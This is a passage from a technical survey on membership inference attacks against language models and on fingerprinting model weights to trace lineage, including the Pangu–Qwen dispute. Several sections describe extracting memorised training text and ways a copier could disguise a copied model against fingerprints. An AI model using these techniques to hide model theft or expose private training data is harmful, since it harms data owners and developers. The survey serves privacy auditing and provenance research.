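$$\Lambda = \exp\left(\frac{(2.1 - 2.6)^2 - (2.1 - 2.0)^2}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right) = e^3 \approx 20$$

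so this loss is about 20 times as likely if the poem was in the training data. Only about 0.6% of models trained without the poem would have a loss this low. Now suppose that training on the poem lowers the average loss only from 2.04 to 2.0. Even a loss of 1.9 would then give a ratio of just 1.13, which is almost no evidence.

With 256 reference models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training images for one classifier and 27.6% for another. It identified 1.4% of the training sentences for a small GPT-2 model trained on them 20 times. The loss test identified 0.1% or less in all three cases.

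A positive result is also less reliable when training texts are rarer among the candidates. With the GPT-2 figures, about 93% of positive results would be correct if half the candidates were training texts, but only about 12% would be if one in a hundred were. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a similar drop on models trained with standard precautions against overfitting, and recommends using LiRA to rank examples by risk rather than to identify a few as certain training examples.

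### What the weights add

LiRA needs only one thing from the unknown model, its loss on the example, which some online services reveal without giving out the weights. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) argued in *White-box vs Black-box* that further access, even to the weights, would not help, because under their assumptions about training the best possible test depends only on the loss.

An earlier experiment had suggested that gradients reveal more than outputs about whether an example was in the training data. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, reasoned that training pushes the gradient on each training example towards zero, so the gradients on other examples should look different. They trained a network to recognise the difference and tested it on a public image classifier. It was right 74.3% of the time, compared with 54.5%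 for a test that used only outputs and 50% for guessing. Activations alone gave no advantage over outputs. But the output test was weak by later standards, and LiRA has since outperformed this kind of gradient test without using gradients.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, point out that the assumptions in Sablayrolles and colleagues' theoretical argument don't fit ordinary training, which takes steps of a fixed, fairly large size. For such training they derive an optimal test that needs the gradient and the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The intuition is that the gradients of all the training examples roughly cancel out at the end of training, so if a record was among them, the combined gradient of the others should point slightly in the opposite direction to its own.

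Their test uses no reference models. The table gives its AUC on three small networks:

| Data | Loss test | LiRA | Test using the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping records | 0.531 | 0.644 | 0.703 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.542 |
| Photos of clothes | 0.507 | 0.578 | 0.594 |

On the shopping records, it caught 13.7% of training examples at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.7% for LiRA. To calculate the opposing push, the investigator must have all the other training records, and performance fell severely without them. Suri and colleagues also gave the other records to a test based on outputs, to check whether having them was enough to explain the result. That test had an AUC of 0.737 and theirs had 0.791, so the weights did seem to help. The method suits an auditor with the developer's cooperation much better than someone with a leaked file. It would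 also be hard to scale up, since a full Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. For gpt-oss-120b, that would be more than $10^{22}$ entries, although approximations can avoid storing them all.

Newer tests for language models use other internal quantities. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses attention patterns, and the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes memTrace, which also uses hidden activations. It isn't clear that an investigator needs these internal quantities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) gives the model part of a text, has it write many continuations and counts the word sequences that match the real one. It reports matching or beating leading white-box tests.

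For a fine-tuned model, the most useful extra resource may be the base model, which shows how hard the text was to predict before fine-tuning. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) runs each model on the text once and focuses on the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. The tokens it predicts correctly reveal little, because both models usually give them high probabilities.

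### Results that came from dates

Early tests on pretrained language models did badly. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five methods on the Pythia models, whose developers published the training data. On the largest model, with 12 billion weights, the methods had AUCs between 0.511 and 0.558 on the full mixture of text.

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. First, developers train on an enormous amount of text and usually go through it only about once, so each document has little effect. Second, documents overlap. In Wikipedia articles that were not in the training data, an average of 32.5% of seven-word sequences appeared somewhere in it, and for GitHub code the figure was 76.9%. This overlap makes the meaning of "not in the training data" debatable. The tests were also very sensitive to wording. When Duan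 and colleagues changed a few tokens in a training text, the tests classified it with confidence as not in the training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had found the opposite error, in which tests often classified examples as training data when they only resembled it.

Other researchers had reported much better results, often using a test set called WikiMIA. Its training texts are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the texts not used in training are pages from after the start of 2023. A test could therefore succeed by telling old pages from new ones.

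Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how easy that is. They built "blind" classifiers that never used the language model and relied only on features of the text, such as dates and individual words. These beat the best published result on all eight test sets they examined:

| Test set | Measure | Best published test | Blind classifier |
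| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA | training texts caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (passages from books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | training texts caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Even a one-month difference in date can show in a text's wording. Scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase linked to a March conference deadline.

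The published tests may also have detected some real effect of training, but these test sets can't show it. Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers divided texts at random between the training data and a held-out set. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) still includes WikiMIA, which has no such random split, among its three test sets. A blind baseline at least shows how much of a score to discount. In one table of *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), the best test scores 0.85 on GitHub code, but the blind baseline scores 0.79.

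### Four thousand reference models

The weak results on Pythia left open whether the tests were too crude or the task was too hard. Most researchers can't afford to train the reference models that LiRA needs. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 of them, with 10 million to 1 billion weights. Each model trained on a random half of a larger pool of texts from the web dataset C4, so a test could not use a text's date to tell whether the model had trained on it.

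They used 128 reference models for each test, since doubling that number raised the AUC by only 0.2%. When models went through their data once, with 20 tokens of text per weight, LiRA did better than guessing but never reached an AUC of 0.7:

| Weights in the model | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
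| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

These figures show no steady trend with model size, so they are a poor basis for predicting results on a frontier model. Repeating training data had a clearer effect. The AUC was 0.744 for a 44-million-weight model trained twice on half the data, compared with 0.620 for one trained once on all of it. Over ten passes, the AUC for a 140-million-weight model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Membership inference should therefore work better on fine-tuning data, which developers often repeat, than on a web page that appeared once in pretraining.

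Results for individual texts were unstable. For many training texts, LiRA's chance of identifying them was close to 50%, and the result could change with the random seed that set the order of training. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training texts for the 140-million-weight model, 713 were. This is clearly better than chance, but an investigator who relied on the ranking would wrongly accuse the developer of using the other 287.

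Hayes and colleagues regard LiRA's results as an upper limit on what tests that use less compute could achieve in the same setting. That is reasonable for tests that only measure a fixed model's loss, but the results don't prove that no other method could do better.

### Training the model to reconstruct a text

In February 2026, Yin, Morris and colleagues proposed changing the unknown model's weights through further training (*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*). They hypothesize that this training can bring out a text the model partly remembers more easily than it can teach the model a new one.

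Active Data Reconstruction splits each candidate text into a beginning and an ending. The model writes up to 32 continuations of the beginning, and reinforcement learning rewards those that share words and phrases with the ending. After 30 to 200 training steps, the investigator samples new continuations and uses their similarity to the real ending as the membership score. The investigator needs the weights to train a copy of the model.

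If the reward depended only on the real ending, training might teach it to the model whether or not the model had seen it before. Yin and colleagues therefore mix the real ending, $g_0$, with seven endings from other candidate texts and reward a continuation $\hat{y}$ for its best match:

$$r(\hat{y}) = \max_{0 \le j \le 7} \text{sim}(\hat{y}, g_j)$$

A model that has memorized the text should be more likely to move towards $g_0$ than one that hasn't. A second version, ADRA+, gives the real ending more influence if an older, loss-based test already suggests that the text was in the training data, so its score depends partly on that test.

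The table compares ADRA+ with sampling continuations without further training and with the best of five loss-based tests. The rows for distillation, where a model learns from another model's written reasoning, use the first version.

| Stage | Test set | Active reconstruction (AUC) | Sampling only | Best loss-based test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | BookMIA | 0.784 | 0.736 | 0.633 |
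| Pretraining | Harder version of WikiMIA | 0.606 | 0.543 | 0.506 |
| Pretraining | Scientific papers | 0.924 | 0.815 | 0.711 |
| Fine-tuning | AIME maths problems | 0.859 | 0.727 | 0.783 |
| Fine-tuning | Olympiad maths problems | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.703 |
| Fine-tuning | Aya instructions | 0.665 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Fine-tuning | WildChat conversations | 0.656 | 0.569 | 0.662 |
| Distillation | Reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.984 | 0.904 | 0.706 |
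| Distillation | Reasoning from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.852 | 0.808 | 0.817 |

(The paper's text gives 0.970 and 0.869 for the last two results.)

Active reconstruction beat plain sampling every time, so the extra training does reveal a signal that plain sampling misses. It is less certain that this signal is always memory of the training data, because several of the largest gains came from test sets where the training texts were older than the others. The scientific papers in the training data were from April 2023 or earlier, and the others were from after 2025. The AIME problems used for training were from 2021 to 2024, and the rest were from 2025. On BookMIA, the score of 0.784 is well below the 0.914 that Das and colleagues' blind classifier achieved without a language model.

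The olympiad problems are a fairer test because Yin and colleagues divided them at random. On these problems, active reconstruction only matched the best loss-based test, which compares the fine-tuned model's loss with that of an earlier model in the same family. It scored higher than that test, 0.685 against 0.601, when the model had learned from paraphrased problems. Active reconstruction could therefore be useful to an investigator who has no suitable earlier model or who suspects paraphrasing.

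The near-perfect distillation result is good evidence that the method can identify a student's teacher, but not that it can tell which of the teacher's solutions were in the training data. Each pair of candidates consisted of two solutions to the same problem, one by DeepSeek-R1 and one by Gemini, and the student had learned from only one of these models. A student that had picked up its teacher's style could reconstruct that teacher's solutions more closely, even for problems it had never seen.

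A control model could separate these explanations. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats its test on a "blind" model with entirely different training data. Any success on the blind model must come from differences between the texts, so only success beyond that level on the model being tested counts as evidence of training. For the AIME and distillation tests, the control would be the model from before fine-tuning.

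### Why a high score is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that these tests have a more basic problem than badly chosen test sets. To accuse a developer, an investigator has to show that the test would rarely give the same result if the developer had left the text out. This requires knowing how models trained without the text behave. For a large commercial model, outsiders don't know the rest of the data or the exact training procedure, and retraining would cost too much anyway.

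Investigators usually estimate the false-positive rate on other texts that they know were not in the training data. But a low rate on those texts doesn't guarantee a low rate on the text being tested. Suppose a test treats low loss as evidence that a poem was in the training data. Half of all models trained without a certain poem would give it a low loss, while every model gives other unseen poems a high loss. The estimated false-positive rate from the other poems would be zero, but the rate for this poem would be 50%.

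An investigator can reduce the difference in dates by comparing suspected texts from just before the model's cutoff date with texts from just after it, but this works only for texts from that short period. The developer may also have collected data from their source long before the cutoff, in which case none of the suspected texts were in the training data.

Another approach compares a model's loss on a published text with its loss on drafts that the author never released. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text affects what else is written on the web. They imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still have a lower loss on the published version than on a copy with the other name, because Wikipedia has so much about Harry Potter.

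One statistical method for limiting false accusations, described by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, works with existing tests and is meant to control the share of positive results that are wrong. But any such guarantee has to assume something about how the model treats texts it wasn't trained on, which Zhang and colleagues say is unknown.

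The argument is convincing for large models with secret training data. It is weaker for a small fine-tune of a public base model, because an investigator can realistically train reference models with and without the text. The investigator would still have to guess the rest of the fine-tuning data and the training recipe, so the estimated false-positive rate would depend on those guesses.

### Planted texts

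Authors can avoid the problem by preparing for it before they publish. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing a string at random from a large set and hiding it in the text, for example in a part of a web page's code that readers don't see. Later, the author ranks every string in the set by the model's loss. If the model had no contact with the chosen string, all the strings were equally likely to be the chosen one, and the chance that it ranks in the top $k$ of a set $\mathcal{X}$ is

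$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

With 1,000 possible strings, a test that counts a top-ten rank for the chosen string as a detection has a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The author doesn't need reference models or any knowledge of the training data, because the randomness comes from the author's choice of string. That choice must be truly random, and the string must not influence anything else on the web, so it should be meaningless.

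The guarantee covers only false positives. A developer's filters may remove hidden strings, and a model may not memorise a string that appeared only once in training, so a poor rank doesn't show that the developer left the text out. Planting strings also can't help with text that is already published. Watermarking spreads a similar random signal through the wording by favouring certain words according to a secret key. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this signal even when only 5% of the training text carried it.

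### Testing a whole collection at once

Dataset inference here means testing many texts together to find out whether a developer trained on the collection. Averaging scores over many texts can reveal a difference that is too small to show whether any one text was in the training data. If scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.55 means that the average scores of training texts and other texts differ by about 0.18 standard deviations. With 1,000 independent texts in each group, the measured difference would typically be about four standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

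Averaging over many texts also amplifies any other small difference between the groups. If published articles are slightly more polished than the drafts an author kept back, a large enough sample will produce an equally strong result for a model trained on neither. The held-back texts therefore need to come from a random split made before publication, and even then the published half may influence other pages. A blind model can help detect a difference in style, but it may not detect the effect of those pages unless it was trained on them too.

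### Extracting long passages

The most direct evidence that a text was in the training data is that the model reproduces it. The text must be hard to guess, since any model would continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8". The opening of a news article, by contrast, has countless plausible continuations. If they were all about equally likely, the chance of a model producing the real one without having learned it would be roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can count the continuations exactly. But the chance is close to zero for an unpredictable passage of at least 50 tokens and a short prompt that doesn't contain it.

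*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 14 models had memorised of 200 books, in more than 3,000 experiments. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the book's first few words, the model produced nearly all of it almost word for word, and this did not depend on lucky random samples.

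If a model reproduces a whole novel in order, that is very strong evidence that the book's text was in the training data, because no summary or fan page could supply it. The text might have come from a collection of pirated books, a website that had posted the novel, or many overlapping excerpts. Other books by the same author, or other models from the same developer, might give a different result.

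Failure to extract a book is weak evidence that the developer didn't train on it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that LiRA had correctly ranked highest, using the first 50 tokens of each as the prompt. They calculated that even the easiest text would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens exactly right.

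## Tracing which earlier model a model was built from

It is usually easier to establish which earlier model a model was built from than to prove that a text was in its training data. Proving the latter is hard partly because nobody outside the company can retrain a frontier model without that text. A network trained from scratch starts with random weights, so two networks that started separately differ in billions of arbitrary numbers. Further training usually changes those numbers only a little, so a model built from an earlier one keeps most of them.

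Two unrelated matrices of random numbers, each with 4,096 rows and columns, typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.0002 of zero. By contrast, if fine-tuning changes a matrix by 16% of its size, as in the SFT stages that Shiromani measured, and the change is at right angles to the original, the old and new matrices still have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

Training data affects how closely two models' weights match much less than the random seed does. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2026) trained four small language models, one for each combination of two random seeds and two datasets. The embeddings of models with the same seed lined up clearly, although their datasets differed. Models with different seeds showed no significant match, even when trained on the same data. Their explanation is that rotating all of a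 network's internal coordinates together leaves its output unchanged, so the loss does not push the coordinates to rotate during training. This holds exactly for plain gradient descent but only approximately for Adam.

### Fingerprints that survive disguise

Comparing two models weight by weight is enough to show that one is an ordinary fine-tune of the other. The comparison fails if someone who copied the model reorders its hidden units, which doesn't change its output.

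Attention layers offer another disguise. The query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$ affect attention only through their product, apart from adjustments for token position. As with the two matrices in a LoRA adapter, a copier can change both without changing the product, using any invertible matrix $C$:

$$(W_Q C)(W_K C^{-\top})^{\top} = W_Q C C^{-1} W_K^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

An investigator can therefore compare the products instead of the separate matrices. Reordering the model's embedding dimensions shuffles the rows and columns of $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ but doesn't affect its singular values. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) builds a fingerprint from these singular values and from the eigenvalues of $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, which stay the same under the change by $C$ for a similar reason. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues) also uses the singular values of attention products.

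Ordinary fine-tuning has a limited effect on such a fingerprint. If it changes a matrix $M$ by $\Delta M$, no singular value can move by more than the largest singular value of the change:

$$|\sigma_i(M + \Delta M) - \sigma_i(M)| \le \|\Delta M\|_2$$

The drawback is that singular values discard all information about direction, so two models that share no weights can have similar ones.

*SELF* also warns that dishonest accusers can exploit HuRef, an earlier fingerprint. HuRef combines weight products with the embeddings of chosen tokens, so an accuser can pick tokens that make two unrelated models look alike. A fingerprint that uses only the weights prevents this because there are no tokens to choose.

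### Aligning two models before comparing them

Another approach is to undo the disguise first. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, do this in five steps:

1. Find the tokens that both models' vocabularies contain, and take those rows from each embedding table. About 100 shared tokens are enough.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every column of one table and every column of the other. Each column is one embedding dimension.
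3. Pair the columns one to one so that the total similarity, ignoring signs, is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing. If dimension 1 matches dimension 7 with a similarity of −0.98, the copier probably moved it and flipped its sign.
4. Apply the same reordering and sign flips to the first model's query and key matrices.
5. Score the similarity of the matching matrices in each layer, and average the absolute scores over all layers.

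If the models have different numbers of layers, the program first pairs the layers in the same way as the columns.

The score in the last step has to ignore rotations inside the attention layer. Let $X$ be a query or key matrix with one row per embedding dimension. The table of inner products between its rows, $K = XX^{\top}$, is the same after any rotation $U$ of the columns, because

$$(XU)(XU)^{\top} = XUU^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$$

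The score, called centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models' tables:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{H(K_A, K_B)}{\sqrt{H(K_A, K_A)\, H(K_B, K_B)}}$$

where $H$ measures how closely the entries of two tables rise and fall together. Zeng and colleagues use a version that leaves out the diagonal entries, where each row is compared with itself, and corrects for chance. Without this correction, unrelated models look far too similar.

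They tested AWM on 90 pairs of independently trained models with about 7 or 13 billion weights. The average similarity was below 0.5% and the highest was 1.5%. They also tested 60 models with known parents, ten for each kind of change. They report these results as standard deviations from the average for unrelated models, and the table converts them back into similarities. The last column shows how many derived models HuRef detected with a threshold that allowed 1% false positives.

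| Change to the earlier model | Lowest AWM similarity | Found by HuRef |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | almost 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 10 of 10 |
| Adding image, video or audio input | 82% | 10 of 10 |
| Upcycling | 42% | 9 of 10 |
| Further training on 0.5 to 5.5 trillion tokens | 38% | 5 of 10 |
| Pruning | 3.8% | 8 of 10 |

(Upcycling copies a model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token. Pruning removes layers or units to make a smaller model.)

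AWM separated all 60 derived models from all 90 unrelated pairs, mostly by very large margins. The margin was much smaller for Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta pruned from a model with 8 billion weights and trained further. Its similarity of 3.8% is only about two and a half times the highest unrelated score. The false-positive rate is also uncertain. Finding no false positives among 90 independent pairs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and these pairs are not independent, because they came from only 20 models.

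Merging wasn't one of the six kinds of change. If a developer averages two fine-tunes of the same base model, the result is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_0 + \Delta_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_0 + \Delta_2) = \theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)$$

so the base weights $\theta_0$ are still there in full. An investigator should have no trouble identifying the base model, though it may be harder to tell which fine-tunes went into the merge.

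A copier might still defeat AWM by multiplying the normalisation layers' scale factors into the neighbouring matrices and then rotating all the embedding dimensions together. Zeng and colleagues argue that a copier can only reorder, flip or rescale the dimensions because each has a separate scale factor, but this restriction no longer applies once the factors have been moved into the matrices. AWM's pairing step doesn't check for such rotations, though they would leave the singular values of the attention products unchanged.

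Cruder ways of disguising a model's origin damage the model more than they hide where it came from. Zhang and Goldstein, who also align embeddings, added random noise as large as the weights to the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B. Its score on a multiple-choice test fell from 50% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the alignment was still 99.8% of its maximum. They also replaced another small Qwen model's tokenizer, reset all its embeddings to zero and trained it further. After 1.6 billion tokens, the embeddings showed no significant match with the original. By 4.8 billion tokens, all 896 embedding dimensions matched again, presumably because the new embeddings had to work with the old layers.

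### What an exact p-value adds

A similarity score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of unrelated models, so the result depends on the choice of unrelated models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) avoids this dependence by testing the null hypothesis that the two models started from independent random weights.

Their test turns the arbitrary order of hidden units into an advantage. A developer draws every unit's starting weights in the same way, and standard training treats all the units alike. A model with its units shuffled was therefore exactly as likely to arise as the real one. The investigator makes $T$ shuffled copies of the first model and measures how similar each is to the second. If the real similarity is $s$ and the shuffled ones are $s_1, \ldots, s_T$, then

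$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{t : s_t \ge s\}}{T + 1}$$

Zhu and colleagues break ties at random, so if the models are independent, the real copy is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking. With 99 shuffled copies, it will come first one time in a hundred, so a p-value threshold of 0.01 gives a false-positive rate of exactly 1%. This holds whatever data the models were trained on and however the second model was trained, so a developer can test its own model against a suspicious file without trusting the file's supplier.

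Getting a p-value of one in a billion this way would take a billion shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also use a faster test. It matches each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matches follow the original order. With five units, a random matching would be in perfect order one time in 120. Each feed-forward block of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 units, and the test combines the results from all 32 blocks.

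Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was fine-tuned from Meta's Code Llama, which was fine-tuned from Llama 2. The two stages added about 750 billion tokens of training. As a control, they trained two models on the same data with different random starts, and the tests did not link them.

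The fast test also confirms Mensch's statement that Mistral built miqu-1-70b, the leaked model in this report's opening example, from Llama 2. The p-value for miqu-1-70b and Llama 2 70B was below $10^{-307}$, too small for the computer to represent. For Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained separately, it was 0.571.

A copier can defeat the exact test by shuffling the model's units after training. Shuffling can hide a copy, but it can't make the test flag a model that was trained independently. Zhu and colleagues offer a second test for such cases. It matches the two models' units separately in each of two matrices that a copier would have to shuffle the same way, then checks whether the two matchings agree. Its output behaved like a p-value on 141 independent pairs of models, though it isn't an exact one. The test still worked when they replaced any one of a model's feed-forward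 blocks with a new one trained from scratch to imitate it.

Zhang and Goldstein calculate p-values differently. They find the rotation that best aligns two embedding tables and measure its overlap, $c$, with the closest pure reordering. Their bound is approximately

$$p \le n! \, e^{-c^2/2}$$

for $n$ embedding dimensions, where $n!$ allows for the number of reorderings the program could have chosen. For the Qwen model with the new tokenizer, $n$ was 896 and $c$ reached 325.9, which gives a p-value of about $10^{-20806}$. The calculation assumes that unrelated models have a completely random rotation between them, so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

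Even a tiny p-value rules out only the possibility that the two models started from separate random initializations. Two models could share a starting point because one company used the same seed twice, even if neither was built from the other. The tests are also symmetric, so they give the same result for a parent and child as for two children of one parent.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

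Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted Yoon, Chun and colleagues' *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) on GitHub, claiming that Huawei had upcycled the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each attention matrix in every layer. This gave each model four sequences of numbers, one each for the query, key, value and output matrices. They rescaled each sequence to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then measured the correlation between the two models' sequences. If $\sigma_l^M$ is the standard deviation of matrix $M$ in layer $l$, the statistic is

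$$\rho^M = \text{corr}\left( (\sigma_1^M, \ldots, \sigma_L^M)_{\text{Pangu}}, \; (\sigma_1^M, \ldots, \sigma_L^M)_{\text{Qwen}} \right)$$

The correlations were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the outputs, with an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward matrices had similar patterns too. Yoon and colleagues also showed that a model Alibaba was known to have upcycled kept its parent's pattern.

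Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, reported that the accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice for Qwen in Huawei's code. Huawei said it had used some open-source code and followed the licences, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, which also reported that the analysis had disappeared from GitHub. The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but a company can reuse Qwen's code and still train its own weights.

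The statistic's main weakness is that it discards most of the information in the weights. For Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, it reduces billions of attention weights to four lists of 48 numbers. Lists that change steadily from layer to layer can correlate strongly by chance. For example, the correlation between 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 5, 6 is 0.99. Two developers with similar training recipes might produce similar trends without copying any weights. Pairs within the Qwen family scored up to 0.9 in Yoon and colleagues' comparison, so 0.927 is high but not exceptional.

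Independent tests of the statistic gave mixed results. In Zhang and Goldstein's comparison on LeaFBench, a public benchmark, it detected 99% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. On Zeng and colleagues' test set, which had more heavily modified models, it detected eight of the ten upcycled models, four of the ten pruned ones and three of the ten with long further training at the same false-positive rate.

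Later work has not resolved the dispute. Zeng and colleagues mention it as a reason for developing AWM, but they didn't include Pangu in their 150 test pairs. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu Pro MoE in a comparison of 25 models and listed it under "models of unclear origin". Since both companies published their weights, anyone can align the models' attention matrices and compare them. This comparison would provide far stronger evidence than the correlation, because AWM gave known upcycled models a similarity of at least 42%. A low score would be harder to interpret, since Huawei reported training on 13 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as in Zeng and colleagues' longest test.

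### Similar models that share no weights

In *Who Built This Model?* (August 2026), Chen, Shang and Liu tried to distinguish three kinds of model pair: models from separate developers, models of different sizes from one series, and models built from the same base. On their data, the Pangu statistic gave overlapping scores for the first two kinds. AWM couldn't separate them either, but it wasn't designed to, because neither kind of pair shares weights.

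For their own score, Trace, they calculate the overall size of each matrix, $t(W)$, from its singular values. They then correlate the two models' sequences of $t(W)$ across layers, as Yoon and colleagues did with their own statistic, and average over seven kinds of matrix. Trace separated the three groups more clearly than the earlier methods. For attention matrices, however, it is almost the same as the Pangu statistic, because when the weights average close to zero, a matrix's standard deviation is $t(W)$ divided by a constant, which doesn't affect a correlation. The main difference is that Trace adds three feed-forward matrices.

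Trace is useful for guessing which company's recipe produced a model. A high score doesn't prove copying, because two Qwen models of different sizes can score highly even when neither inherited anything from the other. For models that share a base, Chen and colleagues also compare the directions of the singular vectors, which helps distinguish models trained on different amounts of data or with different methods.

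*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (October 2026) compares spectral fingerprints using centered kernel alignment (CKA). When each fingerprint has only one feature, CKA does not depend on the sign of the correlation, so a pattern that rises through the layers can match one that falls.

Internal activations can also be misleading, because separately trained models can have similar ones. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (October 2026), Tang, Wu and colleagues ran seven separately trained models on the same 200 questions and compared their activations. Even after correcting for chance, the similarities ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. When they gave the same architectures random weights, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training had made the models more alike. In one case, a Qwen3 base model was slightly more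 similar to a separately trained Qwen2.5 model (0.685) than to its own chat version (0.674).

Tang and colleagues track how a text's representation changes as it passes through the network, which they call its computational trajectory. Their method, TrFP, records how strongly each layer changes the representation, how that change differs from the next layer's, and how far the representation has moved from its starting point. None of these measurements depends on the order of the units. Tang and colleagues report that TrFP reliably separates related from unrelated models, including after fine-tuning, pruning and merging. TrFP has to run both models, so it isn't a weights-only method.

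Many of these fingerprints may seem more reliable than they are because they were tested on easy cases. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SeedPrints* that most researchers test whether they can recognise a model after fine-tuning, which is considerably easier than recognising it throughout pretraining. Their method looks for traces of the model's random starting weights, which they found persist through prolonged training.

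### Recovering a family tree

With many related models, an investigator can try to work out which was built from which. Distances between the weights show which models are neighbours, but not which came first, because distance is the same in both directions. Suppose A and B are 3 units apart, B and C are 2 apart, and A and C are 3.6 apart. The simplest tree links A to B and B to C. A could be the original, with B as its child and C as its grandchild. C could equally be the original, with B as its child and A as its grandchild, or B could be the parent of both.

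MoTHer, a method that Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen introduced in 2024, uses changes in the distribution of weights to infer which of two related models came first. They found that kurtosis, which they use to measure how common unusually large weights are, tends to rise during general pretraining and fall during later, specialised training. If three models are related by fine-tuning and kurtosis falls from A to B to C, A is probably the original. MoTHer then combines these directions with the distances between the models' weights and chooses the tree that fits best overall. The investigator has to know which kind of training took place, because the expected change in kurtosis depends on it. A tree also gives each model only one parent, so it can't represent a model made by merging several others.

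Changes in structure can also show which model came from the other. Zhang and Goldstein matched the layers of SOLAR-10.7B to those of Mistral 7B and found that SOLAR contains Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24. Mistral has 32 layers, so 16 of them appear twice in SOLAR. A model trained from scratch would not contain near-duplicate layers, so SOLAR must have come from Mistral. Without such a clue, their method can't determine which model came first. They list the relationship between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B as unclear because the technical report is ambiguous about whether Alibaba built the newer model by training the older one further.

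### Distillation leaves no inherited weights

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. If the student starts from its own random weights, none of its weights come from the teacher, however closely its outputs match. Zhu and colleagues therefore count the two models as independent. A negative result from a weight test doesn't rule out distillation.

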